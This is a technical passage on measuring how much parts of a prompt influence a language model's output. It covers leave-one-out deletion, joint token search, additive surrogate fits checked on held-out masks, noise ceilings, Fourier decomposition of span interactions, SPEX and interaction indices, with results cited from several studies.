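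Fitting an additive model to random masks has the same problem. Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite with 128 masks on the same inputs. The annotated block's average best rank was 2.7 without a copy and 13.0 with one, and its score was about a third as large when a copy was present. The scores of all the copies added up to about the score of a single unduplicated block. Summing the scores of spans that state the same fact therefore recovers much of the effect that is missing from the ranking, provided the tester knows which spans those are.

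To find other regions that contain the same fact, Yuan and colleagues had a model write down the fact in the region under test, collected candidate regions, and had the model verify each one. Masking the verified set closed 78% of the gap between masking one region and masking every annotated one. A cruder rule, masking every block that contains the same number or phrase, removed the answers at least as well but covered three times the area, including many blocks unrelated to the fact.

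If A and B state the same fact, even a perfect search that tries removing A, B and both can't show which of them the model used. The auditor can conclude only that the answer depends on the fact.

### Searching for the set directly

The same weakness affects words. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2025) illustrate it in *JoPA* with the prompt "Write a story about a doctor and his patient". Deleting either "doctor" or "patient" changes little because each implies the other, so leave-one-out ranks "his" as the most important word. They look for the k tokens whose joint removal most lowers the probability of the original response, rather than ranking tokens individually. Trying every set is rarely possible, since 98 sentences give 152,096 sets of three.

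JoPA searches instead:

1. Compute, in one backward pass, how sensitive the response's probability is to each token, and start with the k most sensitive.
2. Pick one token in the set and one outside it, favouring sensitive tokens, and swap them.
3. Keep the swap if the response becomes less probable with the new set removed, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

In the first version of the paper, which called the method *XPROMPT* (2024), Chang and colleagues tested it on two 7-billion-parameter chat models with about 110 prompts from each of three datasets. On news items given to LLaMA-2, removing three random tokens left the response at 94% of its original probability, removing the top three by leave-one-out left it at 91%, and removing the three that the search found left it at 60%. On the other two datasets, the difference between the search and leave-one-out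 was only about five percentage points. The search should do better on this measure because it optimizes it directly. A better test is to have the model write a new response and compare its meaning with the original. On that test, the tokens found by the search also changed LLaMA-2's responses more on all three datasets, with similarities of 0.60 to 0.84, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 for leave-one-out.

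The search may fail on exact duplicates, though. In the bridge example with k = 2, suppose it starts with sentences 2 and 5. Swapping sentence 5 for sentence 4 changes nothing while sentence 9 remains, so the search undoes the swap. It also undoes swapping sentence 2 for sentence 4, because that makes the drop smaller. No single swap leads to the pair that matters, and the sensitivities help little because each duplicate's sensitivity is near zero while the other is present. Words like "doctor" and "patient" overlap only partly, so removing one alone still has some effect that can guide the search.

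### Opposing effects and small totals

Some spans make an output less likely, so removing only the top spans can lower the score by more than the total effect. Suppose five spans have additive effects of +6, +3, 0, −3 and −4, for a total of 2. Removing the top span lowers the score by 6, which is 300% of the total effect. Removing the top two brings this to 450%, and it falls back to 100% once the negative spans are also removed.

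Real models can be more confident when given only part of an input. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a photograph that a classifier labels "wash basin" with a confidence of 0.6. When they kept only part of the image, the confidence rose to 0.757. DeYoung and colleagues found the same effect with text. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the average sufficiency of LIME's rationales was −0.154, so the classifier was on average more confident when given the rationale alone than when given the whole passage.

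Dividing by the sum of the positive effects, or by the sum of the absolute values of all effects, keeps the share below 100%. The top span above carries 300% of the net effect, 67% of the positive sum and 38% of the absolute sum. All three figures are correct, but each would give a different impression if reported alone. Both sums also use leave-one-out effects, so duplicates distort them. The clearest report gives the net effect, the positive sum and the negative sum, and shows the curve going above 100% if it does.

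Shares of the effect can mislead when the total effect is near zero. Suppose a document states that Paris is the capital of France, and a tester asks the model for the capital. The answer has a log-probability of −0.05 with the document and −0.10 without it. If removing one sentence lowers the log-probability by 0.04, that sentence accounts for 80% of the effect, but the whole effect is only a change in probability from 95% to 90%. A little noise could even make the total negative. Testers should therefore report the total effect first, and calculate shares only if it clearly exceeds the changes caused by trivial edits, such as deleting a random sentence from an unrelated paragraph. The threshold for "clearly" is a convention, so testers should justify it in each case.

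A small total effect does not show that the model ignored the document, because the same evidence may also be stored in the model's weights, where an auditor can't delete it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports that deletion is poor at distinguishing answers that came from the retrieved text from answers that came from memory, as measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across six models, the drop from leaving out one passage scored between 0.541 and 0.667, and the drop from removing the entire context scored between 0.619 and 0.751. ContextCite with 64 masks scored 0.507 on the one model tested. An auditor can instead change the fact in the document. If the document now says that the bridge opened in 1952 and the answer changes from 1947 to 1952, the model was using the document.

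### Ranking and scoring on the same data

Measured effects are noisy when the score comes from sampled answers or from a random selection of masks. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol, run without control over its sampling temperature, switched between right and wrong answers on 3% of one group of questions when the input was identical. Ranking spans by noisy effects favours those whose effects were overestimated by chance, so adding up the same measurements for the top spans overstates their influence.

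The bias can be large. If 100 spans each have a true effect of 0.1 nats, the total is 10 nats and any five spans carry 5% of it. But if each measured effect has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the five largest measured effects will average about 0.7 nats. They sum to about 3.5 nats, so those five spans appear to carry 35% of the total even though the output depends equally on all 100 spans.

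Splitting the data removes this bias. The tester ranks the spans on one half of the samples or masks, measures the chosen spans on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. In the example, the five chosen spans average 0.1 each on the second half, a share of 5%. Removing the top k spans in fresh runs also removes the bias, as long as the tester measures the full text again too. Using separate data matters more for joint search than for ranking, because joint search compares many sets and keeps the one with the biggest measured drop.

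In this example, noise also lowers the effective number from 100 to about 64. If all the true effects are positive, the tester can correct the denominator by multiplying each span's effect in one half by its effect in the other, then summing these products instead of the squares. Independent errors then cancel on average. With exact token probabilities and one run for every deletion, there is no sampling noise, so these corrections are unnecessary.

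### Distance from the output

*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) applied leave-one-out to ordinary prose. Barenholtz took 20 English fiction documents and 20 TED talk transcripts, and chose a 30-token passage from the middle of each. He gave Llama-3.1-8B the 1,024 tokens before the passage, removed each sentence of that context in turn, and measured the change in the passage's perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well.

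The Gini coefficient of the sentences' effects was between 0.78 and 0.90, and the top five sentences carried 30% to 51% of the total positive influence. If 1,024 tokens hold about 50 sentences, equal influence across sentences would give any five of them 10%. The effect looks fairly concentrated by these measures, but Barenholtz attributes this to recency, because the nearest sentences matter most and influence fades smoothly with distance. Barenholtz therefore concludes that influence is spread broadly over the earlier text.

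To check this, he compared sentences at the same distance from the passage, using 15 documents from each collection. Position in the text then made no difference in the TED talks. In fiction, the first one or two sentences had slightly more influence than their distance predicted, by about a tenth of the average effect, which is consistent with those sentences introducing people the text mentions later. He also found that removing a sentence made the passage harder to predict in about 90% of cases at close range and in 55% to 60% beyond 500 tokens. The result beyond 500 tokens is weak evidence of influence, since deletions with random effects would give 50%.

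Barenholtz uses the model to measure how predictable the 30 human-written tokens are from the text before them. An audit of a model's decision examines the model's own answer, whose main source may well be a sentence thousands of tokens back, so his 30% to 51% is not a suitable baseline. His control for distance still applies. If the five top spans in an audit are also the last five before the answer, comparing them with random spans from the whole document is too easy a test. The tester should also remove spans that are equally close to the answer, or move the top spans further back and measure their effects again.

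## Fitting an additive model and scoring it on held-out masks

Removing the top spans tests only a few masks, all of which the tester picked because a large drop seemed likely. With a weight for each span, the tester can predict the score for any mask by adding up the weights of the spans that remain. To check these predictions, the tester fits the weights on one set of random masks and uses them to predict the scores on another.

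### The procedure

1. Fix a keep rate and draw two separate sets of random masks, one for fitting and one for testing.
2. Run the model on the text that each mask leaves, and record the output score f(m).
3. On the fitting masks, find the intercept b and the weights w₁, …, wₙ that minimize the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights.
4. Predict the score of each test mask as f̂(m) = b + w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ.
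5. Compute R-squared on the test masks:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(m) − f̂(m))² / Σ(f(m) − f̄)²

Both sums run over the test masks, and f̄ is the mean of their scores. An R² of 1 means every prediction is exact, 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the mean, and a negative value means they are worse. Even at an R² of 0.75, the typical error is half the standard deviation of the scores, so the model still makes sizeable errors on individual masks.

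Two penalties are common. Ridge regression adds λΣwᵢ², which shrinks all weights but rarely makes any exactly zero. LASSO adds λΣ|wᵢ|, which sets many weights to zero and therefore suits outputs that depend on few spans. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The tester should choose it by cross-validation within the fitting masks, because choosing λ by its score on the test masks would make those masks part of the fit.

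Some methods also weight certain masks more heavily than others. LIME gives more weight to masks close to the full text, while Kernel SHAP, the regression version of SHAP, gives more weight to masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that weighting all masks equally identified influential sentences better than Kernel SHAP's weighting did, especially when there were few masks.

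A tester who already has leave-one-out effects could use them as the weights and skip the fitting. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tried both options on the internal components of image classifiers. In a vision transformer with 82,944 components, they set a random 5% to zero and predicted the change in output. The predictions correlated with the real outputs at 0.65 with leave-one-out effects and 0.76 with fitted weights. For ResNet-50, an older type of network, the figures were 0.34 and 0.65. Fitted weights should predict outputs under the masks drawn better because they average a part's effect over those masks, while a leave-one-out effect measures it only when everything else is present.

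### Why the test masks must be new

With 98 weights and 32 masks, least squares without a penalty has more unknowns than equations, so it can reproduce all 32 scores exactly, even if they are random numbers. The R² on the fitting masks is therefore 1 whatever the language model does. Using more masks than spans reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the scores are pure noise, n weights fitted on T masks have an expected R² of n/(T − 1) on those masks. For example, 98 weights fitted on 197 masks would appear to explain half the variance, but they would predict the scores on new masks less accurately than the mean would.

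A short text split into five spans has only 32 possible masks, so a random test set will mostly repeat masks from the fitting set. The tester can instead run all 32 and predict the output for each one from a fit on the other 31.

A low held-out R² may mean that the effects don't add up, or only that the fit used too few masks. Suppose each of 98 sentences contributes the same amount to the score. The score is perfectly additive, but a ridge fit on 32 masks with a very small penalty would reach a held-out R² of only about 0.3, because 32 masks constrain only about a third of the 98 dimensions in which the weights can vary. Fitting on more masks shows which explanation is right, because R² keeps rising towards 1 if the score is additive and levels off at a lower value if it isn't.

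The number of test masks also affects how precisely R² is estimated. If the true R² is 0.75 and the scores are roughly normal, 50 test masks give a standard error of about 0.06, which is small enough to tell 0.75 from 0.5 but not from 0.8.

### The noise ceiling

When the score comes from sampled answers, some of its variance is chance, and no function of the mask can predict it. Write the measured score as y = F(m) + ε, where F(m) is the score that unlimited sampling would give and ε is a sampling error with mean zero, independent across masks. The variances add:

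Var(y) = Var(F) + Var(ε)

A surrogate that matched F exactly would still have errors with variance Var(ε). The highest R² that any surrogate can expect is therefore

R²max = 1 − Var(ε)/Var(y)

Suppose the score is the share of 100 sampled answers that match the original. When the true share is near 50%, its sampling variance is 0.5 × 0.5/100 = 0.0025. If the measured scores have a variance of 0.01 across masks, a quarter of that variance is noise and the ceiling is 0.75. A surrogate with an R² of 0.70 has then predicted 93% of what was predictable, and it would be a mistake to attribute the missing 0.30 to interactions. Taking 400 samples per mask would cut the noise variance to about 0.0006 and raise the ceiling to 0.92. (A surrogate can exceed the ceiling by luck on a small test set.)

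The sampling variance is smaller when the true share is far from 50%. With 100 samples, it is 0.0009 at a true share of 90%. The tester should therefore estimate the variance for each mask as p̂(1 − p̂)/99, where p̂ is the observed share, and average the estimates over the test masks. For scores without such a formula, the tester can run each mask at least twice and use the variance between repeats.

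Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, studied the same problem in tracing outputs back to training data, where the noise comes from retraining a model with different random seeds. Let λ now stand for the noise variance of one run divided by Var(F). If the tester averages r runs, the correlation with any fixed predictor is multiplied by 1/√(1 + λ/r), so R² can be at most 1/(1 + λ/r). They estimated λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier, which implies a ceiling of 0.23 with one run, 0.59 with five and 0.85 with twenty. For GPT-2 they estimated λ at 0.39, which implies a ceiling of 0.72 with one run.

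Vary and colleagues recommend estimating the noise and correcting for it rather than averaging over many runs. With two runs per training subset and a correction, they matched the accuracy of the usual five-run evaluation using two to five times fewer retrainings. If the same holds for masks, an auditor with a fixed number of runs should run many masks twice each rather than a few masks many times. The auditor can then correct R² by dividing it by the ceiling. When the score comes from exact token probabilities, it has no sampling noise, so the ceiling is 1.

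### Ranks instead of sizes

Published evaluations often report the linear datamodeling score (LDS) instead of R². Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced it in *TRAK* (2023) for methods that trace a prediction back to training examples. They train models on random subsets of the training data and, for each subset, add up the attribution scores of its examples. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the models' outputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied it to random sets of sentences in a prompt, where each set requires running the model once instead of training a new one.

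A rank correlation ignores the size of errors. Suppose four masks have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 10, and a surrogate predicts 1, 2, 3 and 4. The predictions are in the right order, so the LDS is 1, but R² is 0.38. If every prediction were ten times larger, the LDS would still be 1 and R² would be about −33.

Ignoring size is useful for comparing attribution methods whose scores have different units, and it lets methods that are good only at ranking score well. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that the approximation in Park and colleagues' own attribution method can have a large absolute error and still reliably separate training examples with large influence from those with negligible influence. But a test of additivity needs the sizes, because effects may add up in probability and not in log-odds, or the reverse, while the LDS is the same for both.

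The LDS can also understate how well a surrogate predicts the output. Suppose one sentence determines the output, so that half the masks score close to 10 and the other half close to 0. A surrogate that uses only that sentence has an R² near 1. Adding tiny, meaningless weights for the other sentences puts the masks within each half in random order. R² barely changes, but over many masks the LDS is only 0.75.

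Spearman and Pearson correlations are nearly equal when predictions and scores are jointly normal. Vary and colleagues found that the two versions of the LDS differed by at most about 0.02 across 220 settings. Squaring the Pearson correlation gives the surrogate's R² after its predictions are optimally rescaled. Squaring a Spearman LDS to estimate this R² is unreliable when a few sentences dominate, because the scores then form clusters and are far from normal.

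### Documents that contain the answer

ContextCite applied this test to the sentences of a prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured how well its weights predicted the effects of random deletions. They tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summarization. They reported the LDS and the average size of the errors, but not R². With only 32 masks, the fitted weights matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out effects.

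When Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted the predicted log-odds for the Antarctic example against the actual ones, the points fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the two main sentences being present or absent. The effect of deleting both sentences was nearly the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. The four weights they print give an effective number of sentences of about 2.1, although any smaller weights they left out would raise it.

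The fit for those 98 sentences used only 32 masks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a result from statistics that the number needed grows in proportion to k log n, where k is the number of sentences that matter and n is the total. A document ten times as long therefore needs only modestly more masks if the answer still depends on two sentences. This advantage disappears when the effect is spread over the whole text.

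To find out how often a statement depends on only a few sentences, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted each sentence separately and counted those whose deletion changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. They tested Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. The 95th percentile of the count was 11 for news summaries and 6 for Natural Questions, a set of Google queries paired with Wikipedia articles. The news articles had 32 sentences on average and the Wikipedia articles had 103.

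These counts support locality but don't establish it, because they miss duplicated facts and small effects. If each of 98 sentences contributed 0.5 nats, the total effect would be 49 nats, but the count would be zero because no single deletion would change the probability by a factor of two. The accurate sparse fits make the counts more convincing, since a LASSO fit on 32 masks would predict poorly if the effect were spread evenly.

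Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that additive models fit poorly when many sentences contain the same information, and they advise users to check the fit on a few held-out masks before trusting the weights. A short calculation supports their suspicion. Suppose k sentences state the same fact, any one of them has the same effect on the output as all k, and no other sentence affects it. If each sentence is kept with probability one half, the best additive model has an R² of k/(2ᵏ − 1), which is 0.67 for two copies, 0.43 for three and 0.27 for four.

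The fit was also worse for single words. On DROP, a reading test with questions such as how many field goals were between 20 and 30 yards, word-level weights had a lower LDS than sentence-level weights on the other datasets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. An answer may depend on many words, and words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. A low LDS doesn't show which reason is right, but adding more masks would help tell them apart, since that fixes only the first problem.

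R² has no units, so a tester should report the spread of the scores beside it. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about which party an Australian politician had represented, and the largest weight on any sentence was 0.04. Deleting sentences hardly changed the log-odds, perhaps because the model already knew the answer or because the article repeated it, so even a perfect R² would describe variation too small to matter.

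### Text that is irrelevant to the question

Effects can be additive without being concentrated in a few parts of the input. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) placed irrelevant text before a question with two permitted replies. The text was a list of animals, a block of request metadata, or a short story that varied in either its phrasing or its typing errors. Combining these four kinds of text with three questions gave 12 settings. They divided the text into 10 to 20 slots and filled each slot with one of several options instead of deleting spans. The additive model therefore has a weight for every option in every slot, and the score is the log-odds of one reply against the other.

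They tested 16 models that answered without writing out any reasoning first, using 12,000 random prompts per model and setting. They fitted the weights by ridge regression. The median held-out R² was about 0.75, and the middle 90% of values ran from 0.54 to 0.93. Fits tended to be better for metadata and worse for typing errors.

The scores came from exact token probabilities, so noise can't account for the quarter of the variance left unexplained. Estimation error may explain some of it, particularly for the animal lists, which have 2,000 weights to fit. In a separate experiment, Boix-Adsera and Tessler avoided this error by giving each of ten slots only two options and running every combination. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, separate effects accounted for 87.3% of the variance and joint effects for the rest. In Lauziere and colleagues' experiment with worked examples, the share from separate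 effects was lower but still well over half. These results suggest that additive models are good first approximations for quite different kinds of prompt.

Boix-Adsera and Tessler measured how widely the effect was spread by comparing pairs of prompts that pushed the reply in opposite directions. They calculated the effective number of slots from each slot's contribution to the difference. In their examples, this number was 9.3 of 10 for a list of animals, 17.6 of 20 for a story with varied phrasing, and 4.0 of 12 for metadata, where one field had a large share of the effect.

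The effect was far more concentrated in the Antarctic example because the article contained the answer, and the relevant facts were in two sentences. Nothing in the list of animals could answer the question, so there was no reason for one slot to dominate, and the effect came from many weak associations. A prompt that mixes evidence with irrelevant text could show both patterns, with a few large effects and many small ones.

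The effective numbers are also higher because Boix-Adsera and Tessler calculated them on prompts chosen to be extreme in every slot, so almost every slot made a large contribution. In an ordinary prompt, some slots would hold text with hardly any effect. If the effects in each slot follow the same normal distribution around zero, the expected effective number for a random prompt with n slots is 1 + (n − 1) × 2/π, or about 6.7 for 10 slots and 13.1 for 20. These values still indicate a widely spread effect, but they are a fairer comparison for an audit of a prompt that nobody optimized.

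An additive model can have a high R² whether two sentences account for the whole effect or twenty spans contribute equally. To tell whether the output depends on only a few spans, the tester has to look at the additive model's weights, or remove the spans with the largest weights and see how the output changes.

### How far a good fit extends

A good additive fit also reveals little about how the model produces its score. Shah and colleagues note that modern networks are full of non-linear interactions, so it is not obvious in advance why adding up separate effects should predict their outputs. Boix-Adsera and Tessler say they have no mechanistic explanation for the additivity they found. The model might add up evidence internally, or it might do something more complicated that a sum happens to approximate on the sampled masks.

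The choice of masks can determine whether a score looks additive. Two spans may affect the output only when both are present, as in the pair function, or they may state the same fact, so that either one is enough. No weights fit either case exactly. If the tester keeps each span with probability p, the best possible R² is 2p/(1 + p) when both spans are necessary and 2(1 − p)/(2 − p) when either is enough.

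| Keep rate | R² when both spans are necessary | R² when either span is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

At a keep rate of 0.9, an additive model gets an R² of 0.95 on a function that equals 1 when two spans are both present and 0 otherwise. Most masks keep both spans, and most of the others remove only one, so there are few masks that remove both and reveal the error. The same problem occurs at low keep rates when two spans state the same fact, because few masks keep both.

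The weights also depend on the keep rate, p. When either of two spans is enough, each gets a weight of 1 − p times their joint effect. In the bridge example, where two sentences each give the opening year and removing both has a joint effect of 4 nats, each sentence would get 2 nats at a keep rate of 0.5 and 0.4 at 0.9. At 0.5, the two weights add up to the full joint effect, which matches what Yuan and colleagues saw when they summed ContextCite's scores over copies of a fact.

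Shah and colleagues measured how quickly predictions get worse outside the range of the fit. They fitted weights for the vision transformer on masks that removed 5% of its components. The correlation between predicted and real outputs averaged 0.76 on new masks that also removed 5%, 0.69 on masks that removed 7.5%, and 0.58 on masks that removed 10%. Boix-Adsera and Tessler found a similar limit with text. They fitted their weights on lists in which no animal appeared twice, and the predictions were generally worse for lists with repeats. On other prompts far from the random ones, their additive predictions often stayed accurate. A good fit may therefore extend beyond the sampled masks, but the tester has to check whether it does.

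The surrogate should predict the scores of the full text and the empty text. Checking this needs no extra runs, because the tester has already scored both to find the total effect. For the pair function at a keep rate of 0.5, the best additive model predicts 0.75 for the full text and −0.25 for the empty one, when the real scores are 1 and 0. If an auditor plans to delete one or two sentences from a document, it is also worth testing the surrogate on masks that remove only one or two, since uniform masks almost never remove so few from a long text.

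## Measuring interactions between spans

When an additive model predicts new masks poorly, and neither noise nor a shortage of fitting masks explains the error, the spans must be interacting. Measuring the interaction between two spans takes four runs, with the rest of the text unchanged:

I₁₂ = f(both kept) − f(only span 1 kept) − f(only span 2 kept) + f(neither kept)

For the pair function, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. In the bridge example, where sentences 4 and 9 both give the opening year, it is −0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 4.2 = −4 nats. If both spans raise the score, a positive interaction means that together they raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects (synergy), and a negative one means that their effects overlap (redundancy).

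The interaction between two spans depends on the rest of the text. If a third sentence gave the year, as sentences 4 and 9 do, the interaction between 4 and 9 would be zero with that sentence present and −4 nats with it removed. To get one number for the pair, a tester has to average the interaction over many versions of the surrounding text, which can be made by masking random parts of it.

### Splitting the variance by order

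Suppose the tester keeps each span independently with probability p. Rescale each mask entry so that it has mean 0 and variance 1:

uᵢ = (mᵢ − p)/√(p(1 − p))

For a set B of spans, let u_B be the product of the uᵢ in that set. There is exactly one way to write any function of the masks as a weighted sum of these products:

f(m) = Σ c_B u_B(m)

The sum over all 2ⁿ subsets is the Fourier expansion of f, and the coefficient of the empty set is the mean score. Statisticians call the same split into single, pairwise and higher-order terms the ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. At p = 1/2, the products are parity functions, up to sign.

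Because the spans come and go independently, the products are uncorrelated with each other, and the variance of f is the sum of c_B² over all non-empty sets. An additive model can use only the terms for single spans, and no combination of those can imitate a term for a pair. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, proved that the best additive model leaves exactly the squared coefficients of the sets with two or more members. They were studying subsets of training data, but the proof needs only independent inclusion, so it holds for spans too:

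best additive R² = (sum of c_B² over single spans) / (sum of c_B² over all non-empty sets)

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) shows how to compute the coefficients from interactions like I₁₂. The coefficient c_B equals [p(1 − p)]^(|B|/2) times the average interaction among the spans in B, where |B| is the number of spans in B and the average is over random masks of the other spans. For a single span, the "interaction" is the change in score from adding it.

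For the pair function at p = 1/2, adding span 1 raises the score by 1 if span 2 is present and by 0 if it is absent. Its average effect is therefore 1/2, so c₁ = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. By symmetry, c₂ is also 1/4. The interaction is always 1, so c₁₂ = 1/4 × 1 = 1/4. Each squared coefficient is 1/16, so the total variance is 3/16, and the two single spans account for two thirds of it.

If k spans affect the output only when all of them are present, every non-empty subset of them has a coefficient of the same size at p = 1/2. Of these 2ᵏ − 1 subsets, k are single spans, so an additive model explains k/(2ᵏ − 1) of the variance, the same share as for k sentences that state the same fact. Four spans also form six pairs, so a model with pairwise terms explains 10/15, or 0.67. An R² of 0.67 from a pairwise model therefore doesn't rule out a four-way dependence, just as the same R² from an additive model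 doesn't rule out a pairwise one.

At other keep rates the average effect of span 1 in the pair function is p, so the two single terms contribute 2p³(1 − p) and the pair contributes p²(1 − p)². The additive share simplifies to 2p/(1 + p), the formula given earlier for two necessary spans. If either span is enough, span 1 has an effect only when span 2 is absent, so p and 1 − p change places, which gives the other formula, 2(1 − p)/(2 − p). The same calculation works for larger groups and for double negation:

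| Case | Best additive R² at p = 0.5 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Two spans, both needed | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Four spans, all needed | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Two spans, either enough | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Four spans, any one enough | 0.27 | 0.004 |
| Double negation | 0 | 0.78 |

In the last row, the score is 1 if two negating words are both present or both absent, and −1 if only one is present. Neither word affects the score on average at p = 0.5, but an additive model explains 78% of the variance at p = 0.9 because few masks remove both words.

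An R² therefore can't be interpreted without its keep rate. Measuring it at two keep rates also hints at why a fit is poor. A fit that gets much worse as the keep rate rises suggests repeated information, and one that gets better suggests spans that affect the output only in combination.

### A rough check without fitting a model

Saunshi and colleagues also found a way to estimate how well an additive model would fit without fitting one. They draw a mask m, then make a second mask by copying each entry of m with probability 1/2 and redrawing it otherwise. Each single-span term has a correlation of 1/2 between the two masks, each pairwise term 1/4, and each three-way term 1/8. If the two masks' scores have a correlation of r across many such pairs, the additive share must lie between 4r − 1 and 2r. For the pair function at p = 1/2, r is 0.417 and the bounds are 0.67 and 0.83.

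(The bound that Saunshi and colleagues state counts the mean score as part of the fit, so a score that barely changes looks well explained. Using the correlation avoids this.)

The method needs a large number of runs, but that number doesn't grow with the number of inputs. With 400 pairs of masks, r has a standard error of about 0.04, which becomes 0.16 on the lower bound after multiplying by four. For 98 sentences, those 800 runs are better used for an ordinary fit. The method makes more sense for a text of several thousand words where each word is a span.

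### Finding the interactions with SPEX

A long text has too many possible sets of spans to list. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, assumes that only a few sets have large coefficients and searches for those. Its surrogate keeps only the terms for those sets in the Fourier expansion at p = 1/2.

The search depends on choosing masks with a particular structure.

1. Draw eight random patterns of spans and combine them in all 2⁸ = 256 ways. In each combination, a span stays in if it belongs to an odd number of the chosen patterns.
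2. Run the model on these 256 masks and apply a Fourier transform to the scores. This gives 256 totals, each the sum of the coefficients for a known group of sets.
3. Flip a chosen group of spans in all 256 masks, so that kept spans are removed and removed ones kept, and run them again. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped spans.
4. Repeat step 3 with other groups. When one large coefficient dominates a total, its sequence of sign changes shows which spans are in the set.
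5. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the totals, which can leave other large ones on their own, and continue until no more turn up.

If there are 100 large coefficients, each has about a two-thirds chance of being alone in its total. SPEX runs the procedure three times, each with an independent set of patterns, which raises each coefficient's chance of being alone at least once to about 97%.

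Flipping one span at a time would identify a set directly, but a text of 98 sentences would need 98 rounds. Kang and colleagues instead choose the groups with a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, which needs 40 rounds and tolerates some wrong signs. The total for 98 sentences is 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs, about a thousand times as many as ContextCite used on the Antarctic article. For 8 to 11 spans, the same settings require 16,128 runs. At most 2,048 masks exist for a text that short, so running every mask takes fewer runs.

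Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews, 100 HotpotQA questions and 100 DROP questions. The spans were sentences in HotpotQA and words in the other two datasets. They scored each surrogate on 10,000 random masks per example. The other methods they tested included an additive ridge fit on uniform masks (under the name Banzhaf), LIME and, for shorter inputs, a fit with a term for every pair of spans.

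| Data | Spans | LIME | Banzhaf | All pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | 0.59 | not run | 0.71 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP | 256–511 | 0.43 | 0.44 | not run | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA | 32–63 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
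| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.53 | 0.53 | not run | 0.63 |

Kang and colleagues summarize SPEX's gain over single-span methods as up to 20% on long inputs. Across all lengths, its R² is 0.04 to 0.49 higher than theirs. SPEX has a much smaller advantage over a fit with all pairs, and it does slightly worse than that fit on HotpotQA questions with 32 to 63 sentences. SPEX is mainly useful for inputs that have too many pairs to list.

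On the shortest HotpotQA questions, fits with terms for sets of up to three sentences explained 77% of the variance, and fits with terms for up to four explained 84%. Single sentences therefore account for roughly 38% of the variance, pairs for 25%, sets of three for 14% and sets of four for 7%. For the shortest reviews, the shares are about 84%, 12%, 3% and 1%. HotpotQA questions need facts from several articles, so it makes sense that their sentences depend on each other. Because of this dependence, the additive shares of 72% to 87% in the experiments with worked examples and irrelevant text don't carry over to these questions.

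These results come from two small, old models. DistilBERT, a classifier from 2019, rated the reviews, and a compressed version of Meta's 2024 model Llama-3.2-3B answered the questions. Larger current models may give quite different shares. Kang and colleagues replaced each removed span with a placeholder for an unknown word, and text full of placeholders could create interactions that the original text doesn't have.

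### Interaction indices

SHAP had an average R² of −17.31 on the longest reviews, far worse than predicting the mean every time. Kang and colleagues point out that SHAP is built to divide the total effect among the parts of the input, not to predict the model's output under random masks. Interaction indices, which extend SHAP to pairs and larger sets, differ from each other because they are also built for different purposes.

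The Banzhaf value of a span is its average effect when every combination of the other spans is equally likely, so it is the span's weight in the best additive model at p = 1/2. The Banzhaf interaction of a pair is the average of I₁₂ over the same combinations. A Shapley value also includes part of every interaction among an odd number of spans, three or more. Each span in the parity function of nine spans therefore has a Shapley value of 1/9 but a Banzhaf value of 0.

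Faith-Shap fits a surrogate model with terms up to a chosen order. *TT-FSI* describes Faith-Shap's scores as those of the surrogate with the least error under the Shapley weighting that Kernel SHAP uses. Faith-Banzhaf does the same with equal weights, and its second-order version is the "all pairs" fit above. The Shapley-Taylor index reduces to ordinary Shapley values at order 1, as Sarpong and Commey note. At order 2, it gives each span the effect of adding that span to the empty text and divides everything else among the pairs.

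The formulas that Kang and colleagues list give these values for three spans that work only together, so that f = m₁m₂m₃:

| Index | Each single span | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 | −1/4 | 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 |

For the same function, each span looks helpful, irrelevant or harmful depending on the index. The negative values offset the pairwise terms, which would otherwise add up to 3/2 on the full text. They don't mean that any span lowers the score. A weight from a second-order model therefore means little without its pairwise terms.

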